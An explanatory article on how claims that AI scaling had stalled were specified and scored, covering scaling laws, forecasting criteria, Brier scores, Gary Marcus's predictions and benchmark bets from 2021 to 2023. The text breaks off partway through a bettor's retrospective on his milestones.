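# Claims That AI Scaling Had Stalled: How They Were Specified and How They Were Scored

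## What a claim that scaling has stalled must say before it can be scored

Scaling means improving a neural network by increasing its computing power, training data and number of parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. It accounts for much of the progress in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers long focused on scaling pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions or to reason. Since late 2024 they have also relied on test-time compute, the computing power a model uses to answer a question, for example by writing out its reasoning.

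A stall claim is a public statement that progress from scaling AI has stopped, slowed sharply or is about to do either. Researchers and commentators have made such claims periodically since about 2018, while others have predicted that scaling would soon prove successful. Both kinds of claim are hard to check afterwards, largely because "progress" can refer to several quantities that change at different rates.

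### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It relates the size of a run to the model's loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power law. For computing power C, with c a constant, their formula is

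L = (c / C)^0.05

Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a drop of only 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 (roughly a million) times the compute. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, this relationship is a straight line, which makes it easy to miss how fast the required compute grows.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that loss must eventually stop falling as models scale, because natural text can't be predicted perfectly. They expected their formulas to break down at or before about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. So the paper that made scaling laws famous already contained a fairly well specified stall claim. It gave a measure (loss) and a threshold (about 1.7 nats per token), but a compute budget instead of a date.

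Two years later, the predicted path changed. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that both should grow equally, about 3.2 times each. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, the plan for shrinking each training step, which Kaplan's team had kept the same for runs of every length. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

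The revised formula is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the lowest possible loss. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from data, and researchers can disagree about the estimates. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote the 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", argued in Fortune (2025) that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, unlike gravity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, supports him on that point by treating a scaling law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem.

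None of this predicts exactly what a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. Since then, it often has, but unevenly. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, a 13-billion-parameter model 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80% of the time. The paper compares this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the conditions on a given day.

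Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments, and the paper also shows that a different set-up can make an irregular task improve smoothly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to evidence that loss tracks ability as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Even if that holds, a forecast about loss needs a further argument to support a forecast about a particular task.

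### Six meanings of "stalled"

Taken most literally, "scaling has stalled" means that a larger model's loss is higher than the scaling formula predicted. This is a clear test, but it requires a named formula and loss figures that the leading companies rarely publish.

A second meaning is that each gain requires a larger increase in scale than the last. This has been true from the start, because a power law has diminishing returns, so the claim alone only restates the scaling law. To add something, it must include a rate, for example that the next tenfold increase in scale will bring less than half the improvement of the last one.

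People also say "stalled" when benchmark scores flatten. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation, where the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum score, from stagnation, where they are indistinguishable at lower scores. A saturated benchmark leaves little room to measure further improvement. Stagnation could reflect a real limit of the models, but it could also come from noise or faulty test items. In its analysis, 29 of 60 language benchmarks had a high or very high saturation index. The index compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the expected noise, and it can be high even when scores are low, so a high value doesn't establish that models have solved the benchmark or reached a limit.

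A fourth kind of claim is that models will never gain a particular ability. A model that gains the ability would refute the claim, but no date can confirm it. The addition results show the danger of arguing from present failure. A tester who stopped at 6 billion parameters would have had good evidence that these models could not add, even though larger ones could.

Another claim is that pretraining stops producing gains while other methods continue to produce them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can shift task scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. A person can therefore be right about pretraining and wrong about the models that customers use. Pretraining may also have paused because of price. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief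 research officer, as saying that pretraining is only on hold until the cheaper gains from reasoning dwindle.

The sixth meaning is that usefulness at work stops growing. This is probably what most employers and investors care about, and it is the hardest to measure, because usefulness depends on price, reliability and office habits as well as on the model.

These can differ widely. For example, a company might spend a year training a new model with ten times the pretraining compute of its last one.

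| Meaning of "stalled" | What happened in the invented year | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The error curve leaves its path | The formula predicted a fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.78, and the loss fell to 1.78 | No |
| Each gain costs more | This tenfold increase cut the loss by 0.22; the one before cut it by 0.24 | Yes |
| Benchmark scores flatten | Scores on an old exam went from 94% to 95%, on a new and harder one from 12% to 41% | Yes on the old exam, no on the new |
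| A named ability never arrives | No model could keep a shop's accounts for a month without an error | Yes, so far |
| Pretraining gains end, other methods continue | Straight after pretraining, the old model solved 30% of a set of mathematics problems and the new one 31%; reasoning training took the new one to 70% | Yes |
| Usefulness at work stops growing | Staff saved three hours a week with the model, up from two | No |

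A sceptic could write an accurate year-end column from four of these rows, and an optimist could write one from three. The first and fifth rows are compatible because loss is an average over all kinds of text and can fall without any gain in mathematics. The second row follows from the power law, under which the company would have needed about 13.5 times the compute, instead of ten, to cut the loss by another 0.24.

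### The parts of a scorable claim

Forecasters can test whether a claim is definite enough to score by asking whether a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for users of that forecasting website, credit this test to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction. The claim "AI coding has hit a plateau" fails because a clairvoyant who could see every program written in 2027 would still have to ask what the speaker meant.

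To repair the sentence, its author has to supply resolution criteria, the written terms that decide whether a forecast came true, and a probability.

A claim that scaling has stalled must first name a measure, such as the share of tasks that a model completes in a named set of 200 software repairs. The measure must not rely on broad terms. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, gives "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example of a term with too many meanings.

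The claim also needs a threshold, and defining a plateau as a rise of less than ten percentage points in a year is safer than using five. With 200 tasks and scores near 50%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about five points, so chance would often decide the result under a five-point threshold. The starting score has to leave room for a rise, so the author should void the forecast if the best model already scores above 80%.

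The claim needs a start date and an end date, so that, for example, the best score on 31 December 2026 can be compared with the best on 31 December 2027. It also needs test conditions, which are the part people most often leave out. If a model has a 30% chance of completing a task on each try, and the tries are independent, five tries give it an 83% chance of at least one success. A claim with no limit on attempts could therefore be scored as true or false with the same model. Tools, spending per task and human help need to be specified too, because they can also change the result.

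Someone must also judge. The organisation that runs the task set is the obvious choice, with a second source in case it stops publishing. The last part is the probability, and the repaired claim then reads as follows:

> There is a 70% probability that, by 31 December 2027, no publicly available model will score ten or more percentage points above the best score of 31 December 2026 on this set of 200 software repairs. Every model gets the same tools, one attempt per task and at most $20 of computing per task. The scores are those reported by the organisation that runs the set. The forecast is void if the 2026 score is above 80%.

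In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a 2021 analysis for the research group Rethink Priorities, Gil distinguishes two faults and notes that reducing one tends to increase the other. A question is ambiguous if it has no clear answer, and misaligned if its answer is clear but isn't about what the asker wanted to know. Gil's example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat by the end of 2021, which needed an arbiter to settle. The example of misalignment is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile. It did, but the market settled as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which the department would not give.

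The same complaint applies to the 200 repairs, which are only a stand-in for programming in general. Gil and Metaculus suggest asking several precise questions around the vague one. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* adds that the headline should not be stronger or weaker than the criteria underneath it, a rule that would have improved many newspaper articles on the subject.

### Scoring probabilities and bets

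With a probability in hand, the usual measure is the Brier score. For a forecast p and an outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

(p − o)²

averaged over all of a person's forecasts. Lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that fails to happen scores 0.9² = 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. Had the event happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.16. A permanent answer of 50% earns 0.25 every time.

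Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30 (lower is better). Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed the score for the US Weather Bureau so that forecasters could not gain by claiming certainty they did not have. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and the 90% miss scores 1.62. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing which version each one uses.

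A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss one in ten of their 90% forecasts. A score also needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better, while forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42.

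Many people in this debate never stated a probability but did put up money. A bet carries an implied one. If a bettor loses a when wrong and wins b when right, the expected value is p × b − (1 − p) × a, and this is zero when

p = a / (a + b)

A bet's break-even probability is the chance of winning above which the bet makes money on average. It is 25% for someone who risks $1,000 to win $3,000, and about 91% for someone who offers ten to one, risking $10 for each $1 of possible winnings. The break-even probability is only a lower bound on the bettor's confidence. At even odds, a person who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure would place the same bet. When the stakes are small, the bettor's confidence may be below even that bound, because publicity may matter more to them than the money.

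### Responses to a failed prediction

Suppose that in June 2027 a model scores 15 points above the 2026 record on the 200 repairs. The plateau forecast has failed, and its author can concede immediately or at the end of the year. The author can also dispute the judging, for example by arguing that the repairs had leaked into the model's training data. Another option is to say that "plateau" had always referred to pretraining, which swaps one of the six meanings for another. Or the author can repeat the claim with a later date. An optimist whose breakthrough fails to appear on time has the same options.

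Tetlock documented similar behaviour among political experts. Their defences included saying that their timing was off, that they were nearly right, and that they had bad luck, according to a summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment* by the investment research site CXO Advisory.

These defences are sometimes correct. The traders who lost money on the North Korean launch had a fair complaint, and leaked test items are a real problem. The original wording helps an outsider decide. If the forecast already excluded leaked tasks, the objection applies a rule that both sides had accepted. An objection first raised after the result deserves more suspicion. Changing the date likewise makes a new forecast, and the old one still counts as a miss.

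## Lists of model errors and the 2022 essay on a wall

Between 2018 and 2022, critics of deep learning often showed a question that a model got wrong and inferred that models of this kind lacked something, such as a grasp of the physical world. Anyone can test a later model on the same question, but the critics rarely said what they would conclude if it answered correctly.

### An octopus, a glass of juice and a table

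In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what its speaker wants to communicate, which lies outside the text.

Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only offer stock praise because it doesn't know what ropes and coconuts are. When a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, OpenAI's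 2019 model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

They predicted that a system trained only on text "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". No result can refute this, since any test the system passes may not have been sensitive enough. They also accepted that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from code that comes with examples of correct output. Current chatbots give sensible advice about the bear, but their developers trained them on more than plain text, so the answers don't settle whether plain text is enough.

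Bender and Koller came closer to a test when they discussed models that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. They wrote that if these models matched ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding. In an appendix, they made a claim that could be clearly disproved. They reported that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that no pure language model could. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the same year and trained only to predict text, disproved this by adding three-digit numbers.

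Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published their list of GPT-3's mistakes in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. For each item, they gave the model the start of a short story to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. In another, a lawyer's trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer decide to go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis used these errors to illustrate their conclusion that GPT-3 was not a reliable interpreter of the world. They were judging one model, and did not say which of the prompts a larger model would still fail.

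Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more definite claim in early 2022 in an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*. He argued that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and that the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. One of his examples was an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. LeCun said that no text explains this, so even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text. Anyone could test this claim because it specified an ability and a kind of training. OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year, so the example failed. His wider view, that machines should also learn from video, doesn't depend on it.

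### What happened when people reran the errors

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, tested a newer version of GPT-3 on prompts that earlier models had failed. The new model got between five and seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in an earlier list by Marcus, depending on how strict the marking was. Alexander gave it 4.5 out of 6 on six prompts from the 2020 list, including half a mark for the one about the lawyer. He expected the next, larger model to correct most such mistakes within a year or two. A reader challenged this view, which led to a bet on image prompts. Alexander also said that none of this proved Marcus wrong about the need for a scientific breakthrough.

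In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that newer models had fixed some of the examples but not their cause, the lack of "cognitive models of the world". Davis objected that Alexander had rerun only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could not see whether the new model did worse on the others. When Davis reran the full set from 2020, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers had got worse.

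Davis's objection is serious because language models usually choose words partly at random. Suppose a model gets each of 100 prompts right half the time. It will fail about 50 of them on the first run. If a tester then gives those 50 to the same model again, it will get about 25 right, and the tester could report that half the errors had disappeared. Running every prompt several times on both models being compared would address this problem. Marcus and Davis had published roughly 150 examples that could have been used for such a comparison.

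This effect can't explain the result for GPT-4. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 of the prompts that Alexander had used. A model with an even chance on each prompt would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts. Commenters suspected that the prompts, by then famous, were in GPT-4's training data. One commenter tried reworded versions of two prompts and GPT-4 did just as well, although so small a test is weak evidence.

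Marcus was right that a model can pass old examples and still have the old fault. But if a wrong answer makes it more likely that a model lacks understanding, a right answer must make it less likely, at least slightly. Marcus treated the failures as evidence that models lack understanding and gave the corrections almost no weight. Alexander objected in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that Marcus accepted that each GPT solved more problems than the last, yet could not name a kind of reasoning problem that no GPT would ever solve.

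### The wall in 2018 and in 2022

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. He listed ten limits, including its need for large amounts of data and its trouble telling causation from correlation. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they describe the field as it was then and don't predict its future.

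The argument behind the list came from an experiment Marcus ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on odd ones. For example, they returned 14 for 15. In binary, odd numbers end in 1, and the training examples had all ended in 0. Marcus concluded that neural networks can fill gaps between their examples but can't go beyond them. He therefore recommended combining them with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to variables, as algebra does. He also proposed four challenges, such as answering open-ended questions about any video, but gave no pass marks or dates.

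Four years later, Marcus applied the same argument to large language models in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in Nautilus on 10 March 2022. Some of its main claims could be checked much more fully than others.

| Assertion in the 2022 essay | Measure, threshold or date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning may already be running into scaling limits | "Already", but no measure or threshold | GPT-4 was a large advance a year later |
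| Scaling starts to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense | Four areas, no threshold or date | Reasoning improved greatly; models still state falsehoods |
| Scaling laws might not hold forever | None | Cannot fail |
| Predicting words is not deep comprehension | None | No agreed test |
| Not a single radiologist has been replaced | A count of zero, at the time of writing | A statement about 2022, not a forecast |
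| AI will very likely need symbol manipulation | None | Depends on what counts |
| Deep learning will prove a tiny part of what trustworthy AI needs | None | Open |
| A symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries 3 to 1 at the game NetHack | A score and a date | A past result, not a forecast |

Marcus quoted the essay's clearest dated forecast in order to criticise it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus was right that the five years had passed by 2022, although doing better than radiologists is a different threshold from replacing them.

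Marcus based his suggestion that scaling was reaching its limits on reports about two large language models, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's LaMDA. Later that month, DeepMind's Chinchilla results showed that some of Gopher's weakness came from a poor balance between model size and training data. But Chinchilla's better exam scores are weak evidence about truthfulness or toxicity, so his evidence on those problems still stood.

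In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (June 2022), Marcus explained what he meant by the wall. He cited BIG-bench, a large collection of tests on which bigger models did better at some tasks and not at others, and wrote, "The stuff that isn't scaling is the 'wall'." On this definition, which few readers would have inferred from the title of his essay on the wall, there is a wall as long as any measure stays flat, however fast the others rise.

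In the same exchange, both sides gave probabilities for the same propositions, which is rare in this debate. Alexander gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive without a further paradigm shift, and a 66% chance that it would arrive without a shift towards the symbolic methods that Marcus favoured. Marcus gave a 90% chance that a paradigm shift would be needed and an 80% chance that symbols would be needed, and he accepted both bets. No one can settle the bets until AGI exists and people agree that it does.

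Alexander also gave a 97% chance that, before 2030, a language model would appear that Marcus admitted was significantly better than those of 2022. Marcus has since described one "huge advance" after his essay, so the claim came true and the forecast has a Brier score of 0.0009. It was an easy forecast, and Marcus had agreed with it at the time.

### Seven predictions about GPT-4

Marcus had also offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failed reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and it was basically GPT-3 with more data. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed.

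On Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before GPT-4's release, Marcus published seven predictions in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He also guaranteed that the new model would impress people and "totally eclipse" ChatGPT.

| Prediction about GPT-4 | How definite it was | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will make many stupid errors that are hard to foresee | No error rate | Held |
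| 2. It will pass many old test items, but reason unreliably and be unfit to give medical advice | No pass mark | Held, except that "unfit" is open to dispute |
| 3. It will often invent facts; its safeguards will be too weak or too strong; others will copy much of it | No rate or date | Held |
| 4. Programs such as databases and virtual assistants will not be able to rely on its output | Named uses, no error rate | Doubtful; developers soon built such products, which made errors |
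| 5. It will not be AGI, and alone it will not beat Cicero, Meta's program for the game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or run a versatile household robot | One named opponent | Held on AGI, cars and robots; only a match could settle the Cicero part |
| 6. Alignment will stay unsolved, and people will find hidden bias within days or months | A loose time limit | Held |
| 7. AGI will need more structured systems, and the field will shift from pure scaling to combining methods within a decade | 2032 for the shift; historians' verdict in 2043 | Open; the shift has partly happened |

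Marcus deserves credit for publishing before GPT-4's release and conceding that it would solve many old test items. Several of the failures he described were easy to find. For instance, in the discussion of the 15 prompts, a user showed GPT-4 misidentifying the third word of a sentence.

We learn little from the successful predictions. The first three could have held even if GPT-4 had made 90% fewer errors than GPT-3, since none of them specified an error rate. They also didn't distinguish Marcus's view from his opponents', because Alexander had already agreed that GPT-4 would have many problems. The fourth prediction was riskier, and it has held up the least well.

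Marcus (2025) wrote in *Review of past predictions* that the list had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the seventh prediction pending. He also reissued it for the next model in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, changing little more than the model number and adding that he had been "right on the money" the first time. But a list that fits both GPT-4 and its successor can't show how much the successor improved, which a claim about a wall needs to establish.

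### Was "pure scaling" the target?

Marcus has also reviewed the Nautilus essay several times. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (March 2024), he went through it almost line by line and marked most statements "still true". He acknowledged immense progress but said that the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling wouldn't be enough. He said he would only update the examples and soften the title slightly. Many of the lines he marked as true, such as "Current deep-learning systems frequently succumb to stupid errors", don't specify how often the errors occur. One verdict, that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout, was wrong because Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

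By February 2025, Marcus was using the narrower term "pure scaling", meaning more data and computing power with the same design. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he described a key claim of the essay as being that pure scaling of language models would not lead to AGI. In an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, he again said the essay was about why scaling would not get us to AGI, and said he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in it. He didn't coin the phrase, though he may have been early in applying it to language models. His own 2018 paper opens with a quotation from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, saying that deep learning had "entered diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech.

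The 2022 essay partly supports the "pure scaling" reading. In it, Marcus wrote that the case for scaling had serious holes, and he recommended hybrids over deep learning alone. Three months later he told Alexander that he would admit error if a GPT-10 that was "just bigger" could understand novels and films. He was therefore already distinguishing pure scaling from other approaches in 2022.

However, the phrase "pure scaling" does not appear in the essay, and its title refers to deep learning. The essay also claims that scaling may already be near its limits. Marcus hedged this with "may" and "perhaps", so it can't strictly be scored as false, but it was a poor guide to the following year. In later summaries he repeats the claim about AGI but says much less about whether scaling was near its limits. In 2025 he wrote that he had been agnostic about how many more leaps would come, which is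 consistent with the essay's hedges but hardly with its title.

How to score reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 depends on whether the essay's claim of a wall applied to deep learning or only to larger pretraining runs. These models are deep neural networks that their developers trained further to reason at length before answering, so they count against the broader claim. They support the narrower one because the developers needed a new technique. Marcus takes the narrower view. He also counts R1 as partly neurosymbolic, meaning a mix of neural networks and symbolic rules, because its developers used fixed rules to check some of its answers during training.

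Calling R1 neurosymbolic because of its checking rules stretches the term. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that the 2022 essay calls a hybrid, runs a symbolic search while it plays, whereas R1's checking rules are used only in training, not when it answers a user. In June 2022 Marcus complained that Alexander's phrase "deep-learning-based" was too vague, since it could cover a hybrid in which deep learning was one mechanism among a dozen. "Neurosymbolic" is too vague in the same way if a few checking rules are enough for a system to qualify.

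His warning about reliability has held up better. In 2025 he could point to invented numbers in a paper written with OpenAI's research tool, Deep Research, and models still make confident false statements. He also admitted that he had not anticipated in the 2022 essay how well such a tool might work. He was right that developers would add other methods to language models, including document search, external tools and extra computing time for reasoning. But they mostly built these around a neural network rather than the explicit knowledge and world models he wanted at the core.

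Marcus's film challenge, first proposed in 2014, comes closest to testing the whole argument. A system would have to watch a new film and explain why a character did something or why a line was funny. He told Hoffmann that language models sometimes answered such questions correctly, but far less reliably than an average person. The challenge still has no pass mark. His 2022 promise to admit error is even harder to trigger, because it applies only to a model that is larger but otherwise unchanged. The leading developers no longer build models that way.

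## Benchmark forecasts and exam bets, 2021 to 2023

Between 2021 and 2023, several people made forecasts about AI that specified a measure, a threshold and a date, which most claims that AI had hit a wall lacked. Most of these forecasters underestimated progress, and because their terms were clear, some could see their error within months.

### Forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the model has to produce the answer itself. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. The other two tested whether models could recognise actions in short videos and classify small images altered to fool them.

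Participants on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, predicted what the record on each benchmark would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check whether they had considered the actual result plausible. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per person for each question.

The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The benchmark's creators, including Steinhardt, had written that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that, if that continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just scale. The forecasters' central estimates were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how high these were.

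The table compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results. The 90% interval is the range that the forecasters thought had a 90% chance of containing the result.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual record | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% interval |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside, towards the top |
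| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside, towards the bottom |

The MATH record came from Minerva, which Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast fell due. If the forecast had been scored a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, it would have been almost six points too high instead of 38 points too low. Google built Minerva by further training a large language model on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its working and gave the most common answer from many attempts. The MATH team was therefore partly right that scale alone would not be enough, but the other methods arrived little more than a year later.

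The forecasters' miss on MATH had little to do with low pay, which may have made them careless, or with Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score with no limit on its shape. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

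One reader suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks rose after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Researchers had tried few models on MATH by 2021, so a low score was weak evidence that the benchmark would stay hard. The forecasters should therefore have allowed for a large jump.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. The record scores that June were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's new forecasts for MATH were reasonable, but its central estimate for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, and the result fell far outside its distribution. Steinhardt said at the time that this estimate was too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models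 would already give about 74%.

Knowing the latest results seems to have mattered more than general forecasting skill. In the first round of a separate tournament in 2022, superforecasters (people with strong records on questions of all kinds) gave a 95% chance that the MATH record would be below 55% in 2024. They apparently did not know about Minerva's result. The tournament's AI experts had a central estimate of about 80% for the record.

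GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MMLU with only five worked examples in its prompt, and Steinhardt attributed the gain mainly to scale. This is further evidence against the hint in Marcus's 2022 essay that scaling was near its limits. The 2021 forecasters expected a score of about 52% on MATH by early 2025, but by then reasoning models were scoring above 97% on a sample of 500 of its problems. However, the forecasters overestimated progress on the altered images.

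### A bet against seven milestones

In April 2022, a forum post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds work on AI risk, to treat this as an emergency. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, thought the claim was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of the milestones they listed would occur by a set date.

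| Milestone | Main terms |
|---|---|
| MMLU | An average above 80% in every one of the 57 subjects |
| A very large training run | More than 10^30 calculations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices, to develop one model |
| MATH | Above 90%, with no calculator or computer scripts |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | More than 80% of the competition-level problems solved by the first program submitted, which must pass every test case |
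| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, on questions that were clearly not in the training data |
| Household robot | Washes dishes in an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, with errors in under 1% of tests and in less than 120% of a person's time |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, including mistakes that a human driver prevented |

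They offered even odds for 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. A forum user called Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet and risked $1,500 against their $500.

Barnett and Besiroglu's break-even probability was 50% for the 2026 bet but only 25% for the 2030 bet, so they could reasonably take the later bet without expecting to win it. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet but took it because the odds made it worthwhile.

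Some readers objected that the offer did not contradict the post it was answering. Helm-Burger had to be 75% sure of two or more milestones by 2030 to break even, while the post claimed only a 30% chance of danger. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of artificial general intelligence, so anyone who took the danger seriously should consider them much more likely than 30%. Both points have some force, so the small number of takers is weak evidence of what people believed. Readers also raised the problem that a catastrophe would make any winnings worthless, and one wanted the bet voided if laboratories deliberately slowed down.

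Listing seven milestones was risky for Barnett and Besiroglu. If the milestones were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance below about 23% for the chance of meeting no more than one to exceed 50%. At 30% each, that chance falls to 33%. Milestones tend to be met together, because a better model improves several scores at once, and this would have helped Barnett and Besiroglu somewhat. But Barnett soon realised that several of the seven were much more likely than 23%.

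### Why Barnett and Besiroglu conceded

After Minerva's result, Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, exactly the break-even points. He had relied on descriptions of MATH as a set of difficult competition problems, but when he downloaded it, he found that many only required putting numbers into a formula. He also learned the earlier record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, which was already small and old. He concluded that MATH had been surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

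A bettor on the other side accepted that older models had been better than their scores suggested, but thought Barnett should also move his forecasts earlier, since AI had been further along in April 2022 than he assumed when he made the bet. The bettor offered to replace MATH with a harder benchmark at the same odds. Barnett declined because he knew of no good substitute and did not want to be careless again.

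By November 2022 he expected to lose, and he went through the milestones one by one in a retrospective comment on the bet. He now thought that nearly every prediction had been poor:

- On MMLU, guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years.
- The computing power used for the largest training runs had been doubling every six months. Another 3.5 years of this would mean seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, which was easily enough to reach the cost threshold.
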